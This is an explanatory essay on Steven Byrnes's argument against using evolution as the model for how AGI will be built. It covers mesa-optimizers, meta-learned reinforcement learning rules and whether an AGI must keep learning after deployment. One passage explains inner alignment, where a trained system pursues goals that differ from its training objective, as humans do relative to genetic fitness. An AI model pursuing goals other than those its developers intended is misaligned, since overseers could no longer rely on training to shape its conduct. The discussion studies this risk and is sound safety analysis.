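# Steven Byrnes's argument against evolution as the model for how AGI will be built

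## What Byrnes argued against and what he proposed instead

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly the breadth of human ability, one that can work out how to do things it does not yet know how to do. Evolution is the only process known to have produced a general intelligence, the human brain, and people who think about AGI safety have often used it as a model. In March 2021 Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety in Boston, argued that evolution is the wrong model of how people will build AGI. His post, *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), appeared on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical writing on AI safety. Byrnes preferred a comparison in which the human genome corresponds to code that engineers write, and a lifetime of learning corresponds to the training of an AI system. He did not mean this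 as reassurance, and when a commenter raised the dangers, he answered that he was preparing a "Why we're doomed" article.

### Outer and inner algorithms

Suppose a programmer uses deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from a reward signal, to train an AI to play the arcade game Pac-Man. This involves an inner algorithm and an outer one. The inner algorithm plays the game, taking in the pixels on the screen and putting out moves. The outer algorithm edits the inner one so that it tends to play better over time. It probably does this by gradient descent, which makes many small changes to the network's weights (the numbers that determine what it does), each in a direction that improves the result a little.

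Byrnes finds the same two layers in the history of the brain. Natural selection is the outer algorithm. It edits the brain through the genome, in ways that tend to raise inclusive genetic fitness, which is an organism's success in passing on its genes, counting its effect on relatives. The brain is the inner algorithm, which turns sensory input into movement, among other things. Extending the analogy to AGI leads to the forecast that running gradient descent or some other search on a hard enough problem will produce an AGI as the inner algorithm, much as evolution produced the brain.

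Byrnes thought that people in AI safety invoked this picture fairly often, and that perhaps the most explicit discussion was in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). They call the outer algorithm the base optimizer, and if the algorithm it finds is also an optimizer, they call that a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below". They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible plans or outputs for those that score well on some objective represented inside it. A bottle cap is not an optimizer, because it keeps water in a bottle without running a search. Byrnes kept to "outer" and "inner" because he wanted to cover more than this rather specific kind of system.

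Why would a search produce another searcher? Hubinger and colleagues offer a small model. Let an environment contain *N* kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. The base optimizer has *P* bits of optimization power to spend, where one bit is enough to cut the remaining options in half. Finding an inner algorithm that can do *x* bits of searching for itself costs *f(x)* bits. The rest goes into tuning the inner algorithm in advance, spread over all *N* situations, so the total that each situation gets is

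$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

and the base optimizer picks the *x* that makes this largest. With 1,000 bits left over for tuning, ten situations get 100 bits each, and a thousand situations get one bit each. The *x* bits of searching, on the other hand, go in full to whatever situation the inner algorithm happens to meet. The more varied the environment, then, the more it pays to find an inner algorithm that does its own searching. Plants get by on simple responses that evolution tuned beforehand, while people can plan their way through situations that none of their ancestors met.

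Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. They draw a parallel with evolution but do not predict that AGI will arrive this way. In a footnote they describe the parallel as "an evocative analogy" and to some extent an existence proof, and they do not expect it to hold up under intense scrutiny. They also note that evolution selects DNA, which shapes the brain only indirectly, through what they call an information funnel, whereas gradient descent sets each weight of a network directly.

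### The three ingredients

Byrnes therefore had to define the forecast precisely himself. The evolution analogy, as he calls it, has three ingredients, and a path to AGI counts as an instance only if it has all three.

*Outer + Inner* means that people write and run an outer algorithm, which searches automatically for an inner algorithm.

*Outer As Lead Designer* means that this search does most of the real design work. For Byrnes, the search would be the lead designer if, for example, the finished system contained a reinforcement learner that explores a tree of possible moves, and the system's makers didn't know that it used reinforcement learning or tree search, or why it learned at all. A search that only chose the number of layers and the learning rate for an algorithm that people wrote and understand would not qualify.

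*Inner As AGI* means that the inner algorithm is the AGI by itself, so it can answer a hard question without the outer algorithm running. Humans meet this condition with respect to evolution, because a person can answer a hard question without further generations of evolution.

Byrnes uses the term "outer algorithm" to cover much more than literal evolution. In the comments, he told Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who then worked at DeepMind, that he was lumping all outer-loop optimization together, including evolutionary search and gradient descent. Few people plan to build an AGI by simulated natural selection, so a thesis against that alone would matter little. Including gradient descent makes the thesis relevant to the ordinary way of training neural networks.

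Byrnes rejected only the combination, and readily predicted that AGI would come with two of the ingredients. Without Outer As Lead Designer, the outer loop is a more modest search, in which engineers run their own learning algorithm many times with different settings and keep whatever works best. Byrnes found it "totally plausible" that this would be part of AGI development. Without Inner As AGI, the learning algorithm is a working part of the AGI, active whenever the AGI thinks, which Byrnes considered likely.

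One commenter complained that the post attacked a straw man. Another replied that the comparison with evolution was vague and often left implicit, so a critic had to state the view before criticising it. That is a fair defence of writing a definition, though this one makes Byrnes's position easier to hold. He can accept a lot of automated search and still say that the evolution analogy has failed, as long as people did most of the designing, and "most" is hard to measure.

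### The genome as source code

Byrnes calls his own comparison the "genome = code" analogy, and sets it out with the same Pac-Man player.

| In a human being | In an AI system |
|---|---|
| The genome | The source code for training and running the Pac-Man agent |
| Learning within a lifetime | The training run |
| The way an adult thinks and acts | The trained agent |

This table has no row for natural selection. Engineers design the algorithm instead, which Byrnes calls intelligent design, not evolution. One commenter proposed adding evolution as a top row, comparing genomes that compete over millions of generations with code libraries that compete over thousands of days in an industry. Another pointed out that an automated search over an AGI's settings would correspond to evolution. Byrnes agreed and expected such searches to happen, but he did not think adjusting a handful of settings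 would make the algorithm much harder for people to understand.

Byrnes's comparison of the genome to code depends partly on the genome's small size. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, and only a fraction of that could encode knowledge, while the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has more than 100 trillion synapses. Byrnes concludes that people acquire almost everything they know after birth. In reply to a commenter, he conceded that the number of synapses doesn't measure stored information, but he thought the conclusion held even on very conservative assumptions. This is the same information funnel that Hubinger and colleagues describe, and in this respect a genome does look more like a compact program for learning than like the weights of a trained network.

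Oddly, the Pac-Man agent now appears in both of the table's comparisons. Its training stands for natural selection in the evolutionary one and for a lifetime of learning in Byrnes's own. Shah, who likes the evolution analogy, said that the genome = code analogy seemed fine to him too. The two analogies differ over what happens after training. An adult human keeps learning, but a trained Pac-Man agent doesn't unless someone restarts its training. Byrnes expects AGI to keep learning as the adult does, which the table alone does not show.

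### Four cases

The table applies the ingredients to examples side by side. Neural architecture search, in the second row, is an automated search for a good neural network layout.

| Case | Outer + Inner | Outer As Lead Designer | Inner As AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human brain as a product of evolution | Yes | Yes: no person had a hand in the design | Yes: people think without further evolution |
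| Neural architecture search | Yes | No: it adjusts a few settings in an algorithm that people wrote | Possibly: the search can end before anyone uses the system |
| A person learning over a lifetime | Yes, loosely: an inborn learning algorithm edits knowledge and habits | Yes: nobody writes the knowledge in by hand | No: the learning algorithm has to keep running |
| A language model with frozen weights | Yes: gradient descent edits the weights | Yes: engineers cannot simply read off how the trained model works | Yes, if the model can do all that an AGI must without more training |

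In the row about a person, Byrnes treats the inborn learning algorithm as the outer algorithm and the person's ideas and habits of thought as the inner one, though he admits that this split is not much help here. Someone whose learning algorithm stopped would be like an amnesiac, because even an ordinary conversation requires constantly updating one's knowledge of what is going on.

The language model is the hard case. Gradient descent sets its weights during training. If the developer then freezes them, only the model's activations, the temporary values it computes as it runs, change while it answers a question. It clearly has an outer and an inner algorithm. It also seems to meet the condition on lead design, judging by an example Byrnes gave in the comments. An image classifier multiplies a picture's pixels by giant matrices of numbers and correctly reports a tench, a kind of fish, and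 he is left wondering what just happened. He said this is what he means by the outer loop doing the bulk of the design work. People designed the classifier's general architecture, but gradient descent found the algorithm that the trained network runs, and the same is true of a language model.

The argument then depends on Inner As AGI. Byrnes granted that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, partly fit this description, because gradient descent had built an inner algorithm that knew a great deal about the world and could figure some things out. But he did not think it could keep expanding its knowledge indefinitely without further training. He accepted that the evolution analogy would plausibly be fine if a model with frozen weights could do that, and he expected the most objections on this point. His main dispute with Shah became whether an AGI needs to change its weights while in use.

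### Two routes to a brain-like AGI

Byrnes asks how people might arrive at an AGI that works somewhat like a brain. He divides the brain into two systems. One, built around the neocortex, runs a learning algorithm that takes in sensory input and rewards, builds a predictive model of the world, and takes foresighted actions that tend to bring high reward. The other calculates the rewards and does many other jobs. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls these systems the "learning subsystem" and the "steering subsystem".

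Byrnes considers it unlikely that an automated search will discover the learning algorithm and the reward calculator together, tangled up in a black box whose organisation and behaviour the programmer does not understand. He thinks people will probably design the learning algorithm by itself, trying to understand how it ought to work and writing, testing and revising code. They would mostly ignore the rest of the brain, since an AGI has no heartbeat to regulate and no use for an inborn fear of spiders. They would replace the brain's reward calculator with a reward function of their own, starting with whatever is easy and obvious and adjusting it by trial and error until the system does what they want.

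Byrnes described such a system in more detail in a companion post, which Shah summarised in his Alignment Newsletter in April 2021. The AGI in that post has a world model, a planner, and a value function that estimates expected long-run reward. All three keep learning after deployment. Researchers put most of their effort into making these components learn well and relatively little into choosing the right reward function.

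Shah agreed with analogies to evolution, but he did not think the black-box route described his view. If "learning algorithm" meant a training method such as gradient descent, he did not expect it to be a black box either. But GPT-3 could also learn a new task from a few examples in its input, and he did expect that kind of learning to be a black box. In his analogy, natural selection corresponds to the training method and the human brain to the trained model. So part of the disagreement is over whether "learning algorithm" means the code that trains the model or the trained model's own ability to learn.

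Byrnes also told Shah outright that he did not believe people would be able to follow an AGI's thinking. In a later comment, he said that people write and understand the algorithms that update and consult a machine learning system's stored information, but cannot read the information itself once the learning algorithm has been running for a while. He expected this to remain true of future systems, including ones built on his preferred route.

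### Two uses of evolution

Late in their exchange, Shah said he had mostly been ignoring whether evolution is a good analogy, because the answer depends on what the analogy is for. He thought it was a good analogy for how inner alignment problems can arise, but a poor one for the process by which people will make AGI, at least if that meant literally using natural selection to improve AI systems. Byrnes replied that his post was about the process of making AGI.

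The term "inner alignment" comes from Hubinger and colleagues. A training process scores a system on one objective, but the resulting system may pursue another. The inner alignment problem is to make the two match. (The outer alignment problem is to make the training objective match what the programmers intended.) Human evolution is an example. Evolution selected humans for inclusive genetic fitness, but people care about food, company, sex and avoiding pain, all of which went along with fitness in their ancestors' environment. A child that cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Pain teaches the child to avoid the injury with much less computation. But in new circumstances, people who act on their own goals can reduce their genetic fitness, for instance by deciding not to have children.

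Someone can accept all of this and still agree with Byrnes about how engineers will build AGI. Byrnes himself uses evolution in this second way. In a later comment, he wrote that a learning algorithm with a given reward function will not necessarily produce a system that wants that reward, even if the system fully understands the reward function and knows where it came from. He thought humans were the only example so far of a system with that much understanding. But in January 2025 he still argued, in his review *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, that the evolution of humans is not a great analogy for AGI.

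Byrnes wrote in 2021 that he had "no idea" which of the two routes would make a safe and beneficial AGI easier to develop. He saw very difficult inner alignment problems with both. He wanted to know which route was more likely so that people could devote more of their planning to it.

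## Whether people or automated search will design the learning algorithm

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes's first reason for expecting people to write the learning algorithm is the history of engineering. Engineers who wanted a machine with flapping wings studied how animals fly, worked out the principles, then built and tested machines, rather than evolving body shapes through many generations of automated search. The Wright brothers also took ideas from soaring birds. As far as Byrnes knew, artificial photosynthesis researchers, who try to turn sunlight directly into fuel, used search only for narrow questions, such as which molecule to put at one spot in a human-made design. Byrnes calls this "the usual engineering approach" and expects it to produce AGI too.

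One commenter replied that machine learning differs from these other fields because it already relies on enormous automated searches. The commenter argued that trained models had become far better with very little change in the algorithms that train them, and that if a field's early successes all came from search, it would be unsurprising if later ones did too. Byrnes answered, "Yeah, sure, maybe," and conceded that machine learning researchers would think of evolving a flapping robot, while roboticists probably never would, even if that were the best way to make one. But he pointed out that training algorithms had also changed in important ways over the past decade, such as with the invention of the Transformer, the network design behind GPT-3.

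Given this concession, the comparison with flight is fairly weak evidence. It describes what engineers did in fields where hardly anyone considered a large automated search, but people in machine learning do consider one.

### Which algorithms suit a search

Byrnes also observed that people had invented, understood and programmed every learning algorithm his readers were likely to have heard of. But he approved of using a learning algorithm to produce an image classifier, which raises the question of why people shouldn't also use one to produce the learning algorithm itself.

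He answered that automated search is best for algorithms that need little computation and are "horrifically complicated". The search has to run them millions of times, and people could write simpler ones by hand. An image classifier is a good candidate because a computer can run it thousands of times a second, and it has to capture the shapes and colours of trucks and everything else in the pictures. A learning algorithm is poorly suited to search because it may occupy a supercomputer for weeks, and it rests on a few general principles, such as that something seen once will probably turn up again.

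An automated search would be very slow if each candidate AGI had to learn about the world from nothing before anyone could tell how good it was. A human brain takes years to do this. Byrnes guessed that an early AGI algorithm would need at least weeks or months per run, and he would not have been surprised by more than a year. At that rate, a search would get perhaps dozens of bits of information in all, whereas the training of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, used many gigabytes. Byrnes found it implausible that programmers would wait decades while a search made one slow change after another. He thought they would instead inspect each result, think of improvements and try them out in small tests, as in ordinary engineering.

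Another commenter suggested that a search could get around this problem by copying pieces of a trained brain into the next candidate, so that each one doesn't have to start from scratch. Byrnes thought programmers might well carry knowledge over, but only if they had designed a separate place for it. In a black box that mixes the knowledge with the learning algorithm, a change intended for one could easily alter the other. He granted that this was not a disproof and kept his judgment of "unlikely".

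The commenter who had stressed machine learning's reliance on search raised their estimate of the computation needed for a fully end-to-end route to AGI, in which search does everything, from something like 10²⁸ operations to something like 10³³. They did so because researchers had made weak progress in meta-learning, where one learning process improves another. A computing cluster that performed 10²¹ operations a second would finish the smaller job in about four months and the larger one in about 32,000 years. The commenter still called this a modest update and did not rule out the route, since computers and algorithms both improve.

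Byrnes's point about simplicity is less convincing than his point about cost. A learning algorithm can be short and still be hard to think of. He said that GPT-3 didn't exist in 2015 because nobody had invented the Transformer yet, and he expected AGI to need more inventions of that kind. A short algorithm is also easier for an automated search to find than a long one.

### What a search contributed in 2021

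The most hostile commenter accused Byrnes of ignoring research that contradicted him. The commenter cited "The Bitter Lesson", an essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argues that general methods that exploit more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. The commenter also cited *AI-GAs* (2019), in which Jeff Clune contrasts a "manual approach" to general AI with AI-generating algorithms, where a simple algorithm would produce general intelligence as Darwinian evolution did. Clune argues that the second approach may be the fastest path. There were also working examples of automated search. AutoML-Zero had assembled learning programs from basic mathematical operations, and Co-Reyes and colleagues (2021) had used evolutionary search to arrive at temporal-difference (TD) learning, a central method of reinforcement learning.

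TD learning trains a system to predict future reward by comparing each prediction with the next one. Let *V(s)* be the total reward that the system expects from situation *s*. It acts, receives a reward *r* and finds itself in situation *s′*. Its error is

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

where *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The system then adjusts *V(s)* to make the error smaller, so it can learn from every step without waiting for the end of the game. Had a search invented this by itself?

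Byrnes replied by counting what the search had supplied. To run the best algorithm in the paper, he would first have to write probably many thousands of lines of code, all of it from human knowledge of reinforcement learning. This code would choose the moves, store past experience and adjust the network by gradient descent. He would then add the piece that the search had found, a formula for the loss, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce. By his calculation the formula contained at most 104 bits of information, so the search had picked one formula out of at most

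$$2^{104} \approx 2 \times 10^{31}$$

candidates. That sounds like a lot, but 104 bits is 13 bytes, the space that a computer needs for thirteen letters of plain text. Co-Reyes and colleagues had also deliberately made their search space broad enough to contain existing algorithms, so TD learning was there to be found. And they had no trouble explaining why the winning formula made sense.

Byrnes has since made similar counts for other projects. A search for an improved Transformer yielded 385 bits, and he put AutoML-Zero's contribution at 16 lines of code, which its makers could easily understand. He read Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" as a warning against writing facts about the world into a program, such as the value of a queen in chess. He saw no reason in it to stop writing learning algorithms, because people had written the learning algorithms in all of Sutton's successful examples.

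The count shows whether a search had produced something too complicated for people to follow, which was the question Byrnes cared about most. It is less useful for judging who did the important work. The TD formula is much shorter than the code around it, but that code would learn nothing without a loss to reduce.

A commenter who had read a draft of the post raised a different objection, that reinforcement learning resembles evolution because it shapes the large-scale structure of a network, much as evolution shaped that of the brain. For instance, training might devote the first three layers to vision and a big region elsewhere to language. The commenter said that people might design a few large modules, but that the trend was towards less of this, and expected training to determine most of what happened inside them.

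Byrnes again answered by estimating how much information the design would require. The neocortex has perhaps 180 regions, and he pictured each as predicting one kind of data from another, with its own settings. He guessed that specifying all this would take hundreds or low thousands of bits, but not millions. Automated search, neuroanatomy, or guessing and testing could each supply some of them. People might never know why the best learning rate was 1.85 in region 72 and 1.24 in region 13, but they would still know why the system learned. Byrnes suspected that he and the commenter disagreed only about terminology. They may have agreed about the connections between regions, but the commenter also expected training eventually to shape how a network updates its own weights, which would make part of the learning algorithm a product of search.

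### The price of a black box

Byrnes's last argument is about how fast the finished system would run. Two computers running differently trained networks of the same design go through almost identical steps, multiplying and copying numbers in the same order, and only the numbers differ. Two ordinary programs can require quite different steps, as do a fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, and quicksort, which puts a list in order. Each has its own source code, so a compiler, the software that translates source code into instructions for a chip, can find a good way to run that particular program. For a neural network, the compiler has only the general design to work from, so it has to find one way of running the network that works for any weights.

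This is not a property of the Fourier transform or quicksort themselves. Either algorithm could run through identical steps on different computers if each computer simulated the same simple universal machine, though it would then probably run many orders of magnitude slower. Conversely, Byrnes imagined a "superintelligent compiler" that could read through trillions of weights and detect that a network was laboriously imitating computer memory. The compiler would use the chip's real memory instead, which might make the program run a billion times faster. He did not expect anyone to have such a compiler before AGI.

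If an AGI needed to sort lists and its programmers did not know this, a search over neural networks might build a sorting procedure out of matrix multiplications, but it would be much slower than normal sorting code. Byrnes expected an AGI to need several parts that calculate in different ways, as AlphaStar did, and doubted that a single way of running them would suit them all. A team that worked out the same algorithm by hand would therefore have a faster AGI, "possibly by orders of magnitude", and would also avoid having to run the search.

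The commenter who gave the cost estimates expected the overhead to be much less than tenfold for practically any algorithm that people care about. Developers can choose a network design that suits the most efficient hardware, and training can then find ways to use whatever that hardware does well. For any two algorithms, the overhead is at most twofold, because a chip could hold a circuit for each and leave one idle.

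Byrnes replied that a plain LSTM, an older kind of network that reads its input step by step, would be very bad at tree search. It would have to play out imaginary moves, keep track of its place and then go back to update itself, and he thought it could do this only by something like simulating another computer. He expected the objection that nobody would build an AGI from a plain LSTM, and answered that people would then be inventing better designs, which is what he had been arguing.

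Neither of them offered a measurement, and Byrnes agreed that someone could study the question in more detail. His estimate of "orders of magnitude" is plausible for a design that suits the task badly, but much less plausible for one that people have already adapted to the task, as developers have good reason to do. He also said that a search over assembly code, the low-level instructions that a chip carries out, would avoid the problem, though he didn't think it was feasible.

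### A learned rule that beats hand-written ones

Byrnes allowed in 2021 that some meta-learning research might not fit his description, but added that "those efforts have not led to state-of-the-art results, tellingly". *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) had already described one such effort, which used a search to determine both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from its predictions. The search produced an alternative to the value function (*V* in the formula above). Although the search ran only on toy problems, the resulting rule also worked on Atari video games, where its performance was "non-trivial". That was impressive but not state of the art, so it didn't contradict Byrnes's remark.

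Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, present DiscoRL, a learning rule they developed at Google DeepMind and published in *Nature*. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm has a loss formula that a person wrote. DiscoRL replaces that formula with a second neural network, the meta-network. The meta-network starts with random weights, so its rule is useless at first. A large population of agents, each in its own environment, learns by this shared rule. The researchers estimate how well the agents do, calculate how to adjust the meta-network so that agents would do better, and repeat this until the rule is good. They can then use the rule to train new agents in other environments. The agents also make some predictions to which nobody has assigned a meaning, so the search can find a use for them.

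Oh and colleagues trained one version, Disco57, on the 57 games of a standard Atari benchmark. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a reader's summary of the *Nature* paper, gives its score as 13.86, higher than the scores of earlier hand-designed rules. The score is an interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results. Researchers usually scale Atari scores so that a human player gets 1. Disco57 also did well on two collections of tasks that were not part of the search. Adding these to the search produced a stronger version, Disco103, and the researchers tested both versions on further unseen games, including NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They found that DiscoRL beat or matched the best existing methods on several hard benchmarks.

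People chose DiscoRL's environments, built its agents, and wrote the code for adjusting the meta-network. They also decided that an agent should make predictions and learn by reducing a loss. The search supplied the loss and determined what the extra predictions meant. Co-Reyes and colleagues divided the work between people and search in roughly the same way. The large difference is that their search returned a short, readable formula, whereas DiscoRL's rule is a set of network weights. Oh and colleagues had to analyse it to find out that some of the predictions forecast large rewards, or how random the agent's choices are about to become. DiscoRL is not the total black box that Byrnes had in mind, because people know that it does reinforcement learning, but a search did produce the core of its learning rule.

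DiscoRL also weakens Byrnes's argument that automated search would be too expensive. He assumed that a search would have to run each candidate all the way to AGI before getting any useful information. DiscoRL's search used each trial to calculate a direction in which to change the meta-network, which is more information than a single score. The finished rule then worked for agents with many more parameters and much more data than those in the search. If that holds more widely, researchers could search for a learning algorithm on small, cheap systems and use it on a large one. So far the evidence comes from games and other simulated worlds, where an agent can try again any number of times and scoring is automatic.

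According to *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, the most effective known use of a fixed computing budget is to train one big model, and splitting the budget over millions of tiny ones would achieve less. Developers can tune the training process on small models first, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. Byrnes has since made much the same argument, and he expects researchers who get more computation to keep using it mostly for bigger models and better training. If large-scale search were the future, he argues, the projects that rely on it most should already be producing more than their share of the most impressive results in AI, and he sees no sign of this. In March 2026 he said that the view he had opposed in 2021 had become rather rare, though it was more common before large language models.

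DiscoRL is one counterexample in one branch of the field. But Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that interest in the approach is growing. They also found a severe lack of comparisons between its different methods.

### When a language model writes the code

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, searches over source code. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it as a loop that imitates natural selection. It keeps a population of programs that attempt the same problem. A language model changes some of the better ones, and an evaluator, which the user normally provides, scores the results. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) adds that only correct, high-scoring programs go back into the population, and that the selection also preserves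 some variety among programs, for instance in their length and complexity.

People do much of the work. They write the instructions, the evaluator and a first program for the system to improve. Even stating the goal can be hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months on the effort because they discovered hidden constraints and better ways to score solutions only as they worked.

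By Byrnes's way of counting, if AlphaEvolve's evaluator picks the best of 1,000 programs, its choice supplies about ten bits of information. A hundred such rounds would supply at most about 1,000 bits, far fewer than it takes to write out a program of substantial length. Most of the rest comes from the user's first program and from the language model, which learned to program from code that people wrote. The model's changes are therefore very different from random mutations, and the search needs far fewer attempts than a blind one would. But no engineer thought of those particular changes. In 2021 Byrnes compared human engineers with searches that either adjust a few settings or build a black box, and AlphaEvolve does neither.

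Byrnes's argument about speed hardly applies to AlphaEvolve, because its products are ordinary programs that compilers can handle and people can read. Its method is close to the search over assembly code that he had thought infeasible, but it is practical because it uses a language model that can already program. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists routines for multiplying matrices, circuit designs and code that a compiler had already generated among the things AlphaEvolve has improved. In these cases the search made software and hardware more efficient, whereas Byrnes had expected a search to reduce efficiency.

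Google DeepMind has also used AlphaEvolve on learning algorithms. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* reports new algorithms for games in which players cannot see everything, such as poker. The new algorithms outperformed the best existing ones. One of them, VAD-CFR, is a variant of regret minimization, a method in which a player repeatedly shifts towards the moves that it would have done better to make. VAD-CFR adjusts its discounting to how volatile the learning process is, and it contains mechanisms described in the summary as non-intuitive. People had supplied the basic method, so AlphaEvolve was improving a known family of algorithms, as much human research does too.

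Byrnes's reasons for expecting human engineers to design the learning algorithms apply just as well to an AI that works the way engineers do. If the algorithms rest on simple principles, a system that has read the research literature can use those principles too. If full-scale trials are slow and expensive, it can form hypotheses and run small tests first. The first row of his table, which matches the genome to source code, would still hold, but people might not write the code.

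## Whether an AGI must keep changing its weights while in use

A learning algorithm, whoever writes it, can either stop when training ends or keep running while people use the system. This distinction is decisive under Byrnes's definition, because the evolution analogy needs an inner algorithm that is an AGI by itself. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he thought every AGI must be able to take in raw information and build a web of concepts that can keep growing, with new concepts building on old ones. If someone asks it about a topic that nobody has ever thought about, it should be able to develop the concepts it needs and then answer.

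### Five cases

Byrnes sorted the possible designs by how they come to have this ability.

| Case | How the system builds up knowledge | Byrnes's view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The learning algorithm keeps running while the system is in use | Very plausible |
| 2 | The inner algorithm learns everything from nothing, and the outer search then revises it and starts it again | Too slow for the search to do the designing |
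| 3 | As in Case 2, but most of the knowledge carries over to the next version | People would have to design the store of knowledge |
| 4 | People build the starting knowledge, and the inner algorithm extends it alone | People would have to design the store of knowledge |
| 5 | Training builds the starting knowledge, and the trained model extends it alone | Unlikely, but the evolution analogy would plausibly hold |

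The evolution of the human brain belongs in Case 2, because Byrnes thinks people are born with almost no knowledge. Engineers could not easily repeat that process. Each run would last months or a year, so the search would get only dozens of bits of information, enough to tune an algorithm that people wrote but far too few to design one. Cases 3 and 4 avoid the slow restarts, but only if people decide in advance what kind of structure will hold the knowledge, and that decision determines much of how the AGI works.

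Byrnes favours Case 1. He called it "intelligence via online learning", and most researchers now call it continual learning. He meant that learning is part of answering a question, not just something developers might as well leave switched on after release so that the system keeps improving. If the AGI thinks from time 0 to time 10, what it learns in the first half is critical for what it does in the second.

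In Byrnes's example from economics, an AGI comes across two claims that seem to conflict: demand curves usually slope down, and many studies find that a minimum wage does not cause unemployment. It works out a subtler view that fits both and builds on this view from then on. In Case 1, the same algorithm does this whether the AGI is still in training or already released. With frozen weights, the timing matters a great deal, because gradient descent reconciles the claims during training by editing the network, while after release the trained network has to reconcile them by itself.

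### Two arguments against Case 5

Byrnes called his argument against Case 5 "probably the weakest link" of this part of the post. He accepted that such a system could exist. For example, a snapshot of an adult brain, run forward in time, would start out knowledgeable and keep learning. But he doubted that training would produce such a system.

One of his reasons was that he could not see how developers would reward a model for learning without also rewarding it for what it already knows. Suppose a training task is to read a biology textbook and answer quiz questions. The model can succeed by learning from the book or by already knowing biology, and the more it knows, the less it gains from being able to learn. Developers can easily reward knowledge alone by taking the book away. Evolution could reward learning alone because the genome is far too small to supply a brain with terabytes of knowledge,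 but a Case 5 model has to start with that much.

This argument is weaker for language models than it first appears. Almost every document contains something a model could not have known beforehand, such as the characters in a new novel or notation the writer has just defined. A model that learns these things as it reads will predict the rest better. Training on text therefore rewards this kind of learning, though mostly in small amounts and not on the scale of mastering a new science.

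His other argument was that Case 5 requires solving the same problem twice. Byrnes regards building knowledge in an open-ended way as the core problem of AGI. Gradient descent would have to solve it by storing knowledge in weights, and the trained model would have to solve it again by storing knowledge in activations, using a different method that nobody understands. Byrnes expected developers to succeed with gradient descent, have trouble getting the trained model to do the same, and then keep gradient descent running. If a successor of GPT-3 became an AGI, he expected it to happen this way, through Case 1.

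But engineers would not have to do the work twice, because gradient descent would find the second solution as a by-product of training. It had already found a limited one in GPT-3.

### The exchange with Shah and Ngo

Byrnes had said that GPT-3 definitely did not work the way Case 1 describes, with early learning feeding into later thought. Shah's main counterexample was GPT-3's few-shot learning, which he said worked exactly this way: the model reads a few examples of a task, and what it works out from them is crucial to its answer.

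Byrnes thought this was closer to a person seeing a "banana hat" for the first time. They understand it at once by combining what they know about bananas and hats, without any synapses having to change. Linear algebra is different, he said, because it has too many new concepts built on top of one another.

Shah thought an AI could learn linear algebra by writing to an external memory, or by keeping a very large internal state that did the job of synapses. He also doubted that most people could keep building ideas on top of other ideas without limit, as Byrnes required, especially without paper. He proposed that the central question was whether people could build a reasonably efficient AGI that did not edit its own weights after training, and he thought they could. He would not have been very surprised if constant editing proved more efficient, but he would have been surprised if it proved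 many orders of magnitude more efficient. He expected developers to alternate between training a system and deploying it, with days or more between updates.

Byrnes agreed that this was a crux, but wanted to replace "efficient" with "effective", because he thought a system unable to add to its own structured knowledge would be limited in what it could do, however many resources it used. He asked Shah to imagine starting a job in bicycle repair. A new mechanic gradually learns thousands of connected things, such as how a chain clicks into place on a gear, what a loose chain looks like and how it feels to the rider. The brain stores all this so that the relevant piece comes to mind when it is needed. Working memory and written notes don't have this structure, so a person who puts more into them works more slowly and misses more. Byrnes suspected that an AI with the same problem could not do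 AI alignment research, though it might help people brainstorm.

Shah found this reasonable, but still did not see why the structure had to be in the weights and not in an external memory. The bicycle example shows that a pile of notes is a poor substitute for skill, but it doesn't rule out a better-organised memory, or a system that is much better than a person at searching one.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher and the reader of the draft who had compared reinforcement learning to evolution, was closer to Byrnes on this narrower point. Ngo pointed out that if an AGI's weights were fixed after training, and it learned English in training and French after release, it would use two totally different mechanisms for the two languages. He also asked whether outdated information would stay in the weights after the AGI read a correction. Shah did not find this so strange, because adults seem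 to learn languages differently from children, and one theory of sleep is that it moves the day's experiences into the synapses.

Ngo readily conceded that AGIs would need to edit their weights while in use, but he wanted to know how. He bet on an update rule learned by the training process. If developers instead left ordinary gradient descent running at a lower learning rate, he would move a little towards Byrnes's view. He would also find the evolution analogy less convincing if future AI consisted mainly of many task-specific systems with a great deal of built-in knowledge, because their training would look more like a person acquiring skills.

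In Ngo's position, whether an AGI must keep changing its weights is a separate question from whether it still needs the outer algorithm. A trained model could keep editing its own weights, by a rule it acquired in training, without needing the outer algorithm. It would be an AGI by itself, and so would Byrnes's snapshot of an adult brain, which keeps changing its synapses. Evidence that an AGI must change its weights would therefore refute Shah's view but not necessarily the evolution analogy.

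### The linear algebra test

In March 2026 Byrnes proposed an experiment in which developers would train a language model on data that excluded linear algebra and everything derived from it. They would then put linear algebra textbooks in the model's context window, which holds the text it can read while it works, and ask it tricky questions that the books do not directly answer. Byrnes predicted that the model would fail. A person with the same books would succeed after weeks or months, because her brain would change as she read.

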